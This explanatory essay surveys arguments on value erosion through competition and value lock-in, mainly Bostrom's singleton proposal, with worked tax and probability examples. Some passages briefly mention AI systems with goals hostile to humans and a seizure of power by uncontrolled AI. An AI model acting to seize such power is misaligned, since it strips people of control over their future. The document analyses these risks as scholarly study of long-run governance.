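# Stopping competition from eroding values without locking in bad ones

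## How competition can erode values, and what lock-in means

Value erosion is the gradual loss of what people value because those who give it up do better in competition. Value lock-in is an event after which only a narrow range of values can guide the long-term future, with very little chance that the range will widen again. People who worry about erosion usually propose restraining competition, but this usually requires somebody with the power to enforce the restraint, and that power is one way lock-in could happen. The rise of farming is an example of how unrestrained competition can erode a way of life.

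*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes how competition spread farming. A given piece of land yields more food to farmers than to hunter-gatherers, so farming societies supported larger populations. As they grew, they came into conflict with hunter-gatherers over land and tended to win. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have kept the old way of life if given the choice. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake because nobody chose it, since Stone Age people had no way to make decisions together on a global scale.

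Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. The farmers' descendants also include the richest and longest-lived people who have ever existed. The example therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that competition can lead a whole species to an outcome hardly anyone wanted. Assadi calls the general case an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. That direction can be good or bad. The definition excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections or a market designed to serve customers. It also excludes compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied but that the dominant parties would have accepted at the outset.

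Value erosion adds the judgement that something worth having disappears. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, reached the idea by generalising from safety. Developers racing to build a powerful technology have a reason to cut corners on safety, because safety work slows them down. The same reasoning applies to anything else that reduces performance, and Dafoe's present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter, adds a case from Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for Congress. Zuckerberg planned to respond to any suggestion that the government break up Facebook by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Whether or not he was right, this is the kind of choice that worries Dafoe, in which a society must give up something it wants or lose ground to a rival.

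Erosion could be a catastrophe even if the future keeps some of its value. Assadi argues that fitness and moral worth are different properties, so it would be odd to assume that they always go together. If the best possible futures are vastly better than the merely decent ones, even an imperfect match between fitness and worth could lose most of the value that was possible. The economist Robin Hanson disputes that today's values deserve this protection. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, he argues that they have been drifting fast and becoming maladaptive, and so are less precious than their defenders suppose.

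### Bostrom's two scenarios

*The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), explores what erosion might look like at its worst. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep going in good directions because it has so far produced minds, language, science and rising incomes. This record cannot show that success was likely, because of a selection effect. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before any creature could wonder about its origins, those that did wonder would still look back on unbroken success. And even if past progress was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue. Bostrom develops this last point in two scenarios, neither of which he predicts.

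The mindless outsourcers scenario begins with mind uploading, the scanning of a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate the parts of a mind that handle tasks such as arithmetic or language, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. An uploaded person then has good reason to buy one module after another, first to do the accounts or choose wording, and eventually to make decisions. A certified executive module can scan the person's goals and manage their assets accordingly. Uploads who insist on keeping all their faculties do work that modules could do more efficiently, and over time they lose out to uploads who outsource it.

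This process may end in enormous, intricate and very productive structures, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which most people value only for the sake of the human beings inside them. These structures would contain no human beings, nor any other creature whose welfare matters, and it bothers him that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machinery replacing biology as such, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would count for as much as one made of neurons.

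The scenario depends on whether minds can be split into interchangeable modules. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit a particular executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology, and software that can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them has different limits.

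In the other scenario, all work and no fun, the workers remain conscious. Much of what gives life meaning is done for its own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and bringing up children. The dispositions behind these activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they need not continue to do so. Perhaps success in future will depend on endless, repetitive, intense labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The population would then come to consist of those who are willing to do this work, or who want nothing else.

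Both scenarios sound remote to people in rich countries today. Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, but very few men do, because people evolved to want sex and child-rearing, not reproductive success in the abstract. Average incomes have been able to rise because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations have grown slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploads could remove these limits on population growth. They could copy themselves almost instantly and would need no childhood, so their numbers might double in days. Even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only at a rate of roughly *t*², where *t* is time, while an unchecked population can grow like *e*ᵗ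 and must eventually outgrow those resources. Without limits on copying, average income would fall back towards subsistence, leaving little for activities that earned no income.

Assadi gives a different reason to distrust recent experience. Many practices that look like competitive handicaps are widespread today, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, but technology has changed too quickly for any set of institutions to drive out the others at any one technological level. If progress slows, selection will have enough time to do so. Dafoe makes an economic argument that the gains in welfare and liberty since the industrial revolution may owe much to machines making human labour more productive, which made national power depend on educated and fairly free citizens. A technology that replaced human labour could end that dependence. None of these arguments shows that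 the good trend will reverse, but they remove most of the reassurance that the past two centuries might offer.

Biology gives some reason for hope, since extravagance that looks useless is common there. The peacock's tail survives because only a healthy peacock can sustain one. Perhaps music, play or consciousness would survive in the same way, as a hard-to-fake signal of fitness. Bostrom doubts this, because much extravagant display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Advanced agents could also prove their qualities with fewer resources, much as lenders today look at a borrower's bank statements and not their watch. And some extravagant signals are worthless in themselves. Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, at which chiefs competed by publicly destroying wealth. These points give reason to doubt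 that display would preserve such things as music or play, but they fall well short of showing that it could not.

Bostrom calls the beings on the losing side of both scenarios eudaemonic agents. They stay conscious and keep up worthwhile activities even when these do not help them compete. They can be outcompeted by losing their resources to fitter rivals and dying out. They can also be outcompeted while living on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, if their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom regards this second outcome as a disaster too, because fitness-maximisers would have consumed space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. A remedy such as perfectly enforced property rights might save eudaemonic agents from extinction and still leave them with a tiny share of future resources, because nobody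 yet owns most of the universe.

### What agreement can cure and what it cannot

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk given in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that earlier writing tends to conflate. The first is negative-sum competition, in which every participant ends up worse off than under some available agreement. For example, two civilisations might race to settle the same galaxies, one to fill them with flourishing lives and the other to fill them with paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal). Each uses up vast resources to go faster because it fears that the other will arrive first. Both want the galaxies for something, so both would prefer a slower race that wasted less. Neither side wants the waste, so they could solve the problem by coordinating, though this may be very hard because each needs some assurance that the other will keep its word. Carlsmith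 is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such commitments easier.

Carlsmith uses the name "locusts" for agents that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. If locusts took the place of the paperclip-makers, they might burn each galaxy they reached to get to the next one 1% faster. Their rivals couldn't match this without destroying the galaxies they came for. A truce wouldn't work either, because it would require the locusts to give up the burning, which is what they want.

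The strategy-stealing assumption fails here. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), and his version concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. It holds that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Against the paperclip-makers this looks plausible, because the civilisation with good values can do everything its rival does, just as ruthlessly if need be, and differ only in how it uses the influence it wins. Even then, as the commenter Wei Dai pointed out in an exchange with Christiano, capturing influence is not the same as getting a good outcome from it, and the time spent capturing it may itself be a loss.

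Locusts are an extreme case and may never exist, but Carlsmith argues that milder asymmetries would also do damage. An agent is at a disadvantage if it refuses to lie or steal, or if it has to protect frail biological people. An agent that does not care what its successors value does not have to guard against drift, and one that never stops to reflect may move faster, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards. Carlsmith also suggests that competition may steadily push agents toward being more like locusts. An agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake, and not just for its uses, may gain a small edge, and competition would then spread this tendency.

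Carlsmith is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. If such minds can work without consciousness, competition might eliminate it, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. Nobody knows which is right, and much of the disagreement about how frightening erosion is stems from this uncertainty. Carlsmith thinks a world of unconstrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that nobody should simply let it happen.

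Researchers disagree about whether competition selects for final values or only for skill at gathering resources. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) think future AI systems may be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final values, which would mostly remove the tendency of some values to outcompete others.

### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the long-term future locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. Global value lock-in is the special case that concerns values. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and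 it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it. The three authors also count a lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the future is.

The probabilities in this definition are the forecasts of a hypothetical observer who is extremely well informed, has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and still treats things like the weather as random. They are not anyone's current opinion, so a society could pass the point of lock-in without any of its members noticing.

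Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it is unclear for whom change must be impossible. If a ruler builds guardians that do not want to alter the constitution, for example, it is unclear whether they are unable to alter it or merely unwilling. Defining lock-in by probability avoids this problem. But they admit that their definition puts a dictator who entrenches a rash first guess in the same category as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

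Locked-in values need not be bad. People might well want to lock in basic human rights, or a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some stability may even be necessary, because a society open to every change could later lock in bad values. The authors find it plausible that a good institution would resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Lock-in is dangerous when it preserves the wrong values, or the right ones in a form too rigid to correct.

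Competition can also produce lock-in that nobody intends. Assadi describes how this could happen if technology stagnates. In the past, new technology has repeatedly changed which practices were advantageous, as when industry transformed the farming civilisations that had displaced the foragers. If technology stops advancing, whatever is advantageous at that moment may stay advantageous indefinitely, resulting in a stable equilibrium. Competition might also change what the actors want, so that if they later get the chance to stop competing and choose a future, they choose with altered values. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a related example in which several groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions, and coordination among them becomes permanently impossible. Dafoe includes lock-in in his account of value erosion, describing competition as spreading countries, companies or autonomous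 AI systems "which lock-in bad values".

Erosion can therefore end in lock-in, so it is wrong to treat the two as too much openness and too little. If the universe were full of locusts, with no prospect of ever containing anything else, its values would be locked in about as firmly as under any tyranny. Refusing to lock anything in is not a safe policy by itself, since competition may lock in values anyway.

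### Three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi argues that any one of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future, and that if none of them held, it is hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but have bad long-run effects. Its leaders' choices would then shape the future, for better or worse. No such government has ever existed, although the largest political units have grown from bands to empires to superpowers. It would also have to last. If it broke up into rival states after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

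Strong multilateral coordination could also restrain competition, without a central ruler. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, shared a fishing ground where each boat gained by catching more, but all of them lost when every boat did so. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Arrangements like this can end negative-sum competition. They are much less useful against a party with locust-like values, who gains nothing by joining and whom the others would have to contain by force.

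A strong defensive advantage removes the need to agree. If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The sea gave foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean this kind of advantage until navigation improved, and some of their descendants still live by foraging. The long-run outcome depends on whether defence will have the advantage once technology has matured, which Assadi considers unclear.

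He then turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The later terms are conditional because the three are not independent. For instance, a world too suspicious to form a government may also be bad at keeping treaties. Suppose someone puts the chance of no lasting world government at 0.7, the chance that strong coordination also fails to appear at 0.6, and the chance that there is then no strong defensive advantage either at 0.5. The bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or about one in five. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi offers no estimate of his own. He wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. With three equal factors, the bound falls below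 1% only if each is under about 0.22. That means being at least 78% sure of a world government, just as sure of coordination if there is no such government, and just as sure of a defensive advantage if both are missing. Being 99% sure of any one of them, if the ones before it failed, would also be enough.

The calculation assumes that neither extinction nor a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI happens first. To allow for these, Assadi multiplies the result by the probability that neither does. If the chance of either is 10%, 0.21 becomes 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.189.

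The figure of 0.21 is a minimum because a condition can hold and still fail to help. A world government, for example, might be short-lived or might never use its power to restrain anything. But the bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is *inevitable* when all three conditions are missing, and a sceptic can reject that. If the chance were only even in that case, the minimum would drop to 0.105. The bound also applies to the probability of a future that nobody chose, and some such futures could be quite good. Estimating the probability of serious value erosion therefore also requires an estimate of how often what competition favours differs from what is good, which is where writers in this field disagree most.

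A high probability of value erosion also doesn't show that effort would help. Assadi measures tractability as the probability of erosion if nobody acts minus the probability if people make an effort, and he suspects that the difference is small. People who think impersonal pressures outweigh leaders' decisions have the most reason to fear erosion, but they should expect those pressures to outweigh their own decisions too.

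Efforts to stop this erosion could also make things worse. Bostrom's remedy for his two scenarios is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which may or may not be a government. It could protect eudaemonic agents because it would have no rivals to punish it for doing so. The same lack of rivals would protect a singleton with cruel or mistaken values, and Bostrom grants at the end of his paper that a singleton may increase the risk that "an oppressive regime could become global and permanent". Weaker arrangements would be less dangerous if the wrong people controlled them, but they might not restrain a competitor who refuses to cooperate. Any proposal to stop erosion therefore has to explain how its restraints can be strong enough to last and still let people correct the values those restraints protect.

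## Bostrom's singleton: one world order that steers evolution

Bostrom argues for a singleton by ruling out the alternatives. He supposes that by default something like one of his two scenarios will happen, with either unconscious outsourcers or joyless workers taking over, and asks what anyone could do about it. The rest of his 2004 argument depends on this supposition, so readers who expect competition to keep rewarding consciousness and play have no reason yet to want a singleton.

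Bostrom argues that being fitter does not make an agent deserve the world's resources. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but that would not be a good thing. Few people would openly defend doing nothing on the grounds that fitter agents deserve to win, but Bostrom suspects that a vaguer deference to the natural order has the same effect. People can also influence which type wins. Evolutionary theory seems to guarantee that the fitter one will, but fitness depends on circumstances, many of which people can change.

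People who want to protect eudaemonic lives from competition would have to act together. If some people live eudaemonically while others maximise their fitness, the maximisers win by assumption, however few they are at the start. Bostrom sees only two ways to prevent this. Society can stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or it can change the fitness function, the conditions that decide which kinds of agent or organisation multiply and gain resources. Carlsmith describes nearly the same choice two decades later. In his version, a society that fears a more competitive value system must keep it either from arising or from growing large enough to be dangerous.

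### Why prevention is not enough

Technology could prevent much accidental change. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, and error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. Engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that any random change would almost certainly wreck the machine. Even biological parents could screen embryos for mutations, or use cloning to avoid reshuffling genes.

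But new kinds of agent can also arise in other ways. Uploads that swap mental modules may end up with combinations whose behaviour nobody predicted. Enhancing a mind may alter its character, people change as they grow up, and a new idea can turn a contented hobbyist into a fitness-maximiser. Bostrom thinks that to prevent all of this, a society might have to ban individual experimentation and enhancement, along with any social reorganisation. That would be an extreme form of lock-in, and Bostrom rejects such a "fossilized world" as undesirable in itself.

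His other objection concerns people who are already alive. Some of them would surely upload if they could, copy themselves many times and give up leisure for an advantage. Even perfect control over new variants would not stop their copies from eventually dominating. These people would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He therefore supports prevention only to supplement other measures, when it takes fairly few resources, is ethically acceptable and averts a harm that is clear in advance. One example is a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

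### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect who prospers and who multiplies, so changing the fitness function is less drastic than it sounds. Bostrom therefore thinks it is misleading to describe his proposal as helping the weak, since how a society is set up partly determines who counts as strong. He wants people to adjust the fitness function deliberately, which they now mostly do without meaning to.

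He also doesn't want every niche to favour eudaemonic agents, since that would amount to eliminating all the others. Many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. He wants to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keep that total from falling to zero. If robots that own property but feel nothing added enough to the economy, eudaemonic agents could hold a smaller share of the world's wealth and still have more in total.

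Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing crude and costly. He prefers to tax it and to subsidise minds that keep their faculties together. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the authorities could set the tax high enough for the eudaemonic type to thrive. His other tools include limits on what non-eudaemonic entities may own, guaranteed property rights, and bans on creating the most dangerous agents, such as those with psychopathic tendencies.

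Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would strike the right balance between enjoying wealth and creating more of it. An economist might think it would, and so see no need for a singleton to intervene. On this view, people who value art and friendship already spend their own time and money on them, and nobody today sees a need to tax investment so that people will consume more.

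Property rights may fail. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others in a coup, through a series of small thefts, or by getting laws passed in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover the parts of the universe that nobody owns.

Eudaemonic agents may also come to want other things, or have descendants who do, and their population will then shrink unless at least as many agents convert in the other direction. Bostrom suggests a partial remedy, the safety pact. Before altering their own minds, people would give trusted agents the power to reverse the change if those agents judged that the earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. The pact might catch much accidental change in values, but it could also undo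 improvements, such as the loss of a prejudice that the earlier self would have wanted to keep.

Bostrom's remaining reason is the free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend the money on other things. They might all have preferred that everyone pay into what Bostrom calls a "eudaemonics conservation fund".

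These reasons support different remedies. The remedy for weak property rights is better courts and police, and the remedy for a free-rider problem is public funding, which need not penalize non-eudaemonic agents. The case for taxing rivals rests mainly on the difference in growth rates.

### The tax in numbers

The following example uses invented figures and is not Bostrom's. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all resources and spend enough on living well that their holdings grow by 3% a year. Their rivals start with 1%, reinvest everything and grow by 5%. With continuous growth, the ratio of the rivals' holdings to those of the eudaemonic agents after *t* years is

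R(*t*) = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^((0.05 − 0.03)*t*)

The two sides are equal when e^(0.02*t*) = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / 0.02, or about 230 years. After another 230 years, their original shares are reversed, and the eudaemonic agents hold 1%. Although their share shrinks, their wealth still grows. By the time the rivals draw level, the eudaemonic agents own about a thousand times what they started with, assuming there is still room to grow.

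A 40% tax on the rivals' growth cuts it from 5% to 3%, which keeps the shares at 99 to 1. If the government gives the revenue to the eudaemonic agents, a smaller tax is enough to keep the shares constant. For example, if each side holds half of all resources, a 20% tax takes one percentage point off the rivals' growth and adds one point to the eudaemonic agents' growth, so both grow at 4%. After about seventy years, the eudaemonic agents' half of this economy is larger than 99% of an economy that started at the same size but grew at 3%. Someone who cares about the total, as Bostrom does, might therefore prefer taxing productive rivals to banning them.

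But the authorities must be able to tell the two types apart. In the outsourcing scenario, that means determining whether an agent is conscious, and there is no accepted test for that. A government that got this wrong might subsidise machines that feel nothing and suppress beings whose lives matter. Any tax of this kind is based on a theory of what is valuable, so a government that could never revise the tax would also lock in that theory.

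Suppose an outside power levies no such tax and grows at 5%, starting with a hundredth of the taxing region's resources. The region as a whole grows at 3%, so the outsider catches up after ln 100 / 0.02 years, which is again about 230. The tax preserves the balance within the region, but the region loses its lead over the outsider about as quickly as its eudaemonic agents would have lost theirs without the tax. With uploads, this could happen much faster. If the growth rates were monthly instead of yearly, the outsider would catch up in 230 months, or about 19 years.

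### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton can do this

The outside power illustrates the central step in Bostrom's argument, where selection works on whole powers instead of individuals. A local power can control the evolution of its own population, but favouring eudaemonic activities reduces its output. Powers that put productivity first therefore outgrow the others, which eventually disappear, become marginal or abandon their policies. A government that expects to fall behind may abandon them before any rival overtakes it.

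A singleton avoids this because it has no rivals. Bostrom's definition in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) includes the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. When an audience member raised this with Carlsmith, he agreed that a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to fully developed power-maximisers from elsewhere or be caught in arms races with them. He guesses that life is so rare that humanity may have no neighbours to meet.

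A singleton would also have to prevent internal competition from overturning its constitution. Carlsmith doubts that this is possible without a frightening amount of foresight and control. Selection acts on ideas and organisations as well as on agents, and it isn't clear what stopping all selection would mean. Even the office that collects Bostrom's tax might, over centuries, come to promote the people who are best at expanding it.

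The claim that *only* a singleton could succeed rests on assumptions that are open to question. One is that eudaemonic policies make a society significantly less productive. If eudaemonic agents postponed most of their enjoyment and invested nearly as hard as their rivals, the gap in growth rates might be 0.1 percentage points instead of 2, and the 230 years in the example would become about 4,600. A race for unclaimed galaxies could be over before such a gap made much difference. The claim also assumes that a richer power can dominate a poorer one, or at least claim unowned resources first. If defence were strong enough, a slower-growing region could keep what it had, though its share of the total might keep shrinking.

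Bostrom's broad definition of "singleton" also makes the claim easier to defend. It includes a stable alliance of leading powers, which could equally count as multilateral coordination, the alternative to world government that Assadi discusses. Assadi admits that the boundary is fuzzy, and he isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). A supporter of strong treaties may therefore agree with Bostrom. But if an effective treaty counts as a singleton, Bostrom's conclusion is only that nothing short of effective global coordination will work, which doesn't amount to an argument for world government.

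### What a singleton offers, and what it removes

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and the advantages Bostrom lists follow from this ability. A singleton could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and a space race that consumed resources everyone might have used. It could also steer evolution and prevent extreme inequality, which could arise, for instance, if one state or person gained a decisive lead in superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology and took most of the world's resources. The winner might then form a singleton anyway, but one established beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly.

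The main risk is that the singleton turns out badly and the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbours, and they may intervene. Some of its people can leave, foreign technology gradually arrives, and reformers can point to the success of other countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. A good one might keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce the danger, but the worst rulers would be the least likely to do this.

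Under rivalry between states, societies therefore lose ground both when they spend on things that do not add to their strength and when they are badly run, and these two effects are hard to separate. Bostrom wants to remove the first, but a singleton would remove both, so it would need some other way to discover its mistakes.

His other concerns are more practical. A world order might add bureaucracy that outweighed the gains from coordination, and trying to create one by force could be very destructive. Once it existed, surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable. Even so, Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites the long-run growth of political units, but allows that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised forms harder to establish. If he is right, which kind of singleton forms,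 and how, matters more than whether a singleton is desirable in general.

### The detour through conflict

Bostrom considers how eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. Suppose property rights break down and a general war for resources follows. In ordinary ecology, when two kinds of organism compete for the same niche, the less efficient kind usually dies out. But intelligent agents can form alliances, so the war need not pit all the eudaemonic agents against all their rivals. Mixed coalitions might compete for support instead.

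Human alliances shift, so a weak ally always risks betrayal once the war is won. More advanced agents might bind themselves permanently, by letting others scan their minds or by using technology that controls motivation. Rival coalitions would then bargain for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the coalition that eventually won. Those agents would be permanently safe, because no member could later change its allegiance.

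This weakens the case that eudaemonic agents must die out if nobody intervenes, but it is much less reassuring about how many would survive. Eudaemonic agents in the losing coalitions might get nothing, and those on the winning side would be permanently bound by whatever terms they had negotiated during a war, however unfair or mistaken those terms later seemed. Bostrom also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

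He replies that the detour leads to a singleton anyway, since a permanent alliance that had defeated all its rivals and could enforce basic laws on its members would be one. People could form a singleton directly and avoid the casualties, the spending on weapons and the lost opportunities to cooperate. That is persuasive if they can do it peacefully. But Bostrom grants in a later note that trying to impose a singleton on a world with several strong powers could be costly and dangerous. In that case, forming one directly might involve much the same war. His argument holds only where the powers can agree in advance on roughly what they would otherwise fight over.

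### How minimal and tolerant could it be?

In a November 1998 message headed *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom explained that a singleton, his term for a single world order, could contain many independent minds. It need not be one culture under one ruler, as people tend to imagine. He associated the idea with global efficiency but left open what the world would be efficient at achieving, so a singleton would not necessarily have good values. In later papers he argues that it could be a fairly minimal structure that allowed experiments and rarely disturbed anyone's life.

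Whether that is plausible depends on the form the singleton takes. A democratic world government looks the most familiar, and its citizens could in principle choose and later revise its goals. But uploads that copy themselves could also multiply their votes. If voter numbers grew at the same rates as untaxed resources in the example above, a faction that started with 1% of the electorate would make up half of it after about 230 years and could then repeal any laws that restrained it. To prevent this, the government would have to limit copying or deny votes to some copies. Either policy may be justified, but a government that restricts reproduction or equal citizenship is hardly minimal.

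A stable alliance of leading powers could let each member run most of its own affairs. But a member that relaxed its internal rules would grow faster and might come to dominate the alliance, so the members would need common limits on growth or a way to share the proceeds, along with inspections that satisfied everyone. Bostrom's list of possible singletons also includes a world dictatorship, whose structure would not make it tolerant, and a superintelligent machine so unobtrusive that people would hardly notice it in daily life.

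The form of singleton Bostrom describes that least resembles a government is a self-enforcing moral code. The code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow it and can check who else does, joining is in outsiders' interest. The code may then spread to everyone without a ruler or an army. To count as a singleton, it must be prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole society.

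Such a code might be harder to correct than a government. A parliament has a procedure for changing the law, but perhaps nobody has the authority to amend a code that exists only in its followers' habits. If dissent counts as a breach, anyone who proposes a change risks losing the preferential treatment that made joining worthwhile. A well-designed code could protect criticism and allow revisions, but it would then need an agreed method for deciding when a revision had passed, which would make it more like a constitution.

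Bostrom also imagines a singleton that arises because all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same goals. This kind would need the least enforcement, provided that everyone wanted the same outcome. Two agents who each care only about their own growth have similar values but still have reason to fight. Convergence would also leave far fewer kinds of values guiding the future, which would be good if everyone had converged on the truth but disastrous if everyone had made the same mistake.

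So a singleton could tolerate most of what its inhabitants believe and do, but not threats to its own constitution. Bostrom says as much when he explains that it need not forbid novelty because it could still intervene later if a development turned malignant. Even if it intervened only once a century, it would have to notice when intervention was necessary and be strong enough to succeed. It might have little warning, since a population of uploads that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month. A singleton that rarely used its powers would therefore probably still need more than minimal powers.

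### Colonisers who want to obey

Force becomes much less useful once a civilisation spreads through space, because a government on Earth can't send police to another galaxy in time to prevent anything. Bostrom treats this as a technical problem and proposes a solution in a footnote. The singleton would give every coloniser it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonisers to make sure that any descendants had the same desire. Another would require them to check their descendants more strictly as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

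Approaching zero is not quite enough. Suppose one line of colonisers reproduces once per generation, and the chance of a defection in generation *n* is 1/*n*, starting at *n* = 2. That chance falls towards zero, but the probability that the line stays loyal up to generation *N* is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/*N*) = 1/*N*

which falls towards zero as well, so somebody eventually defects. If the chance falls as 1/*n*² instead, the line has a one in two chance of staying loyal forever. Real colonisers would also multiply, so the risk at each act of reproduction would have to fall faster than the number of such acts rose. This may be achievable with reliable copying, and loyal colonisers could contain the occasional defector, but the checks must improve quickly.

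If the scheme worked, it would closely fit the definition of value lock-in. Before the launch, the colonisers could have had many different fundamental attitudes to the singleton's laws. Afterwards they would all share one, which the scheme is designed to keep from ever changing. If the rules merely forbade conquest and the destruction of galaxies, the scheme would lock in only obedience to a few basic rules, and colonists would remain free to pursue countless different ways of life. But Bostrom wants the singleton to favour eudaemonic agents wherever it governs, so the rules must also specify which agents count as eudaemonic, and the colonisers would spread any mistake in that specification wherever they went.

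The designers could make the rules amendable by building colonisers that want to obey whatever laws the singleton currently has. Distance would limit the benefit, since a correction sent from Earth would take at least about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Colonisers built this way would also obey a tyrant who had captured the legislature. Fixed rules would prevent that but would preserve the founders' errors. The designers could instead have colonisers accept amendments only from a trusted procedure, but they would then have to decide, before the first launch, which procedure to trust and how distant colonists could tell if it had been corrupted.

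Bostrom adds that a singleton could put off large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to guarantee its own stability. His aim is to make the colonisers' obedience reliable, but the delay would also give people time to work out what the colonisers ought to obey. A singleton could wait without losing out because it would have no rival trying to colonise space first.

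## A world government with global policing

A world government is the most familiar form of singleton, but Bostrom's most detailed argument for giving one strong powers concerns weapons, not values. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

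In his main example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people worldwide.

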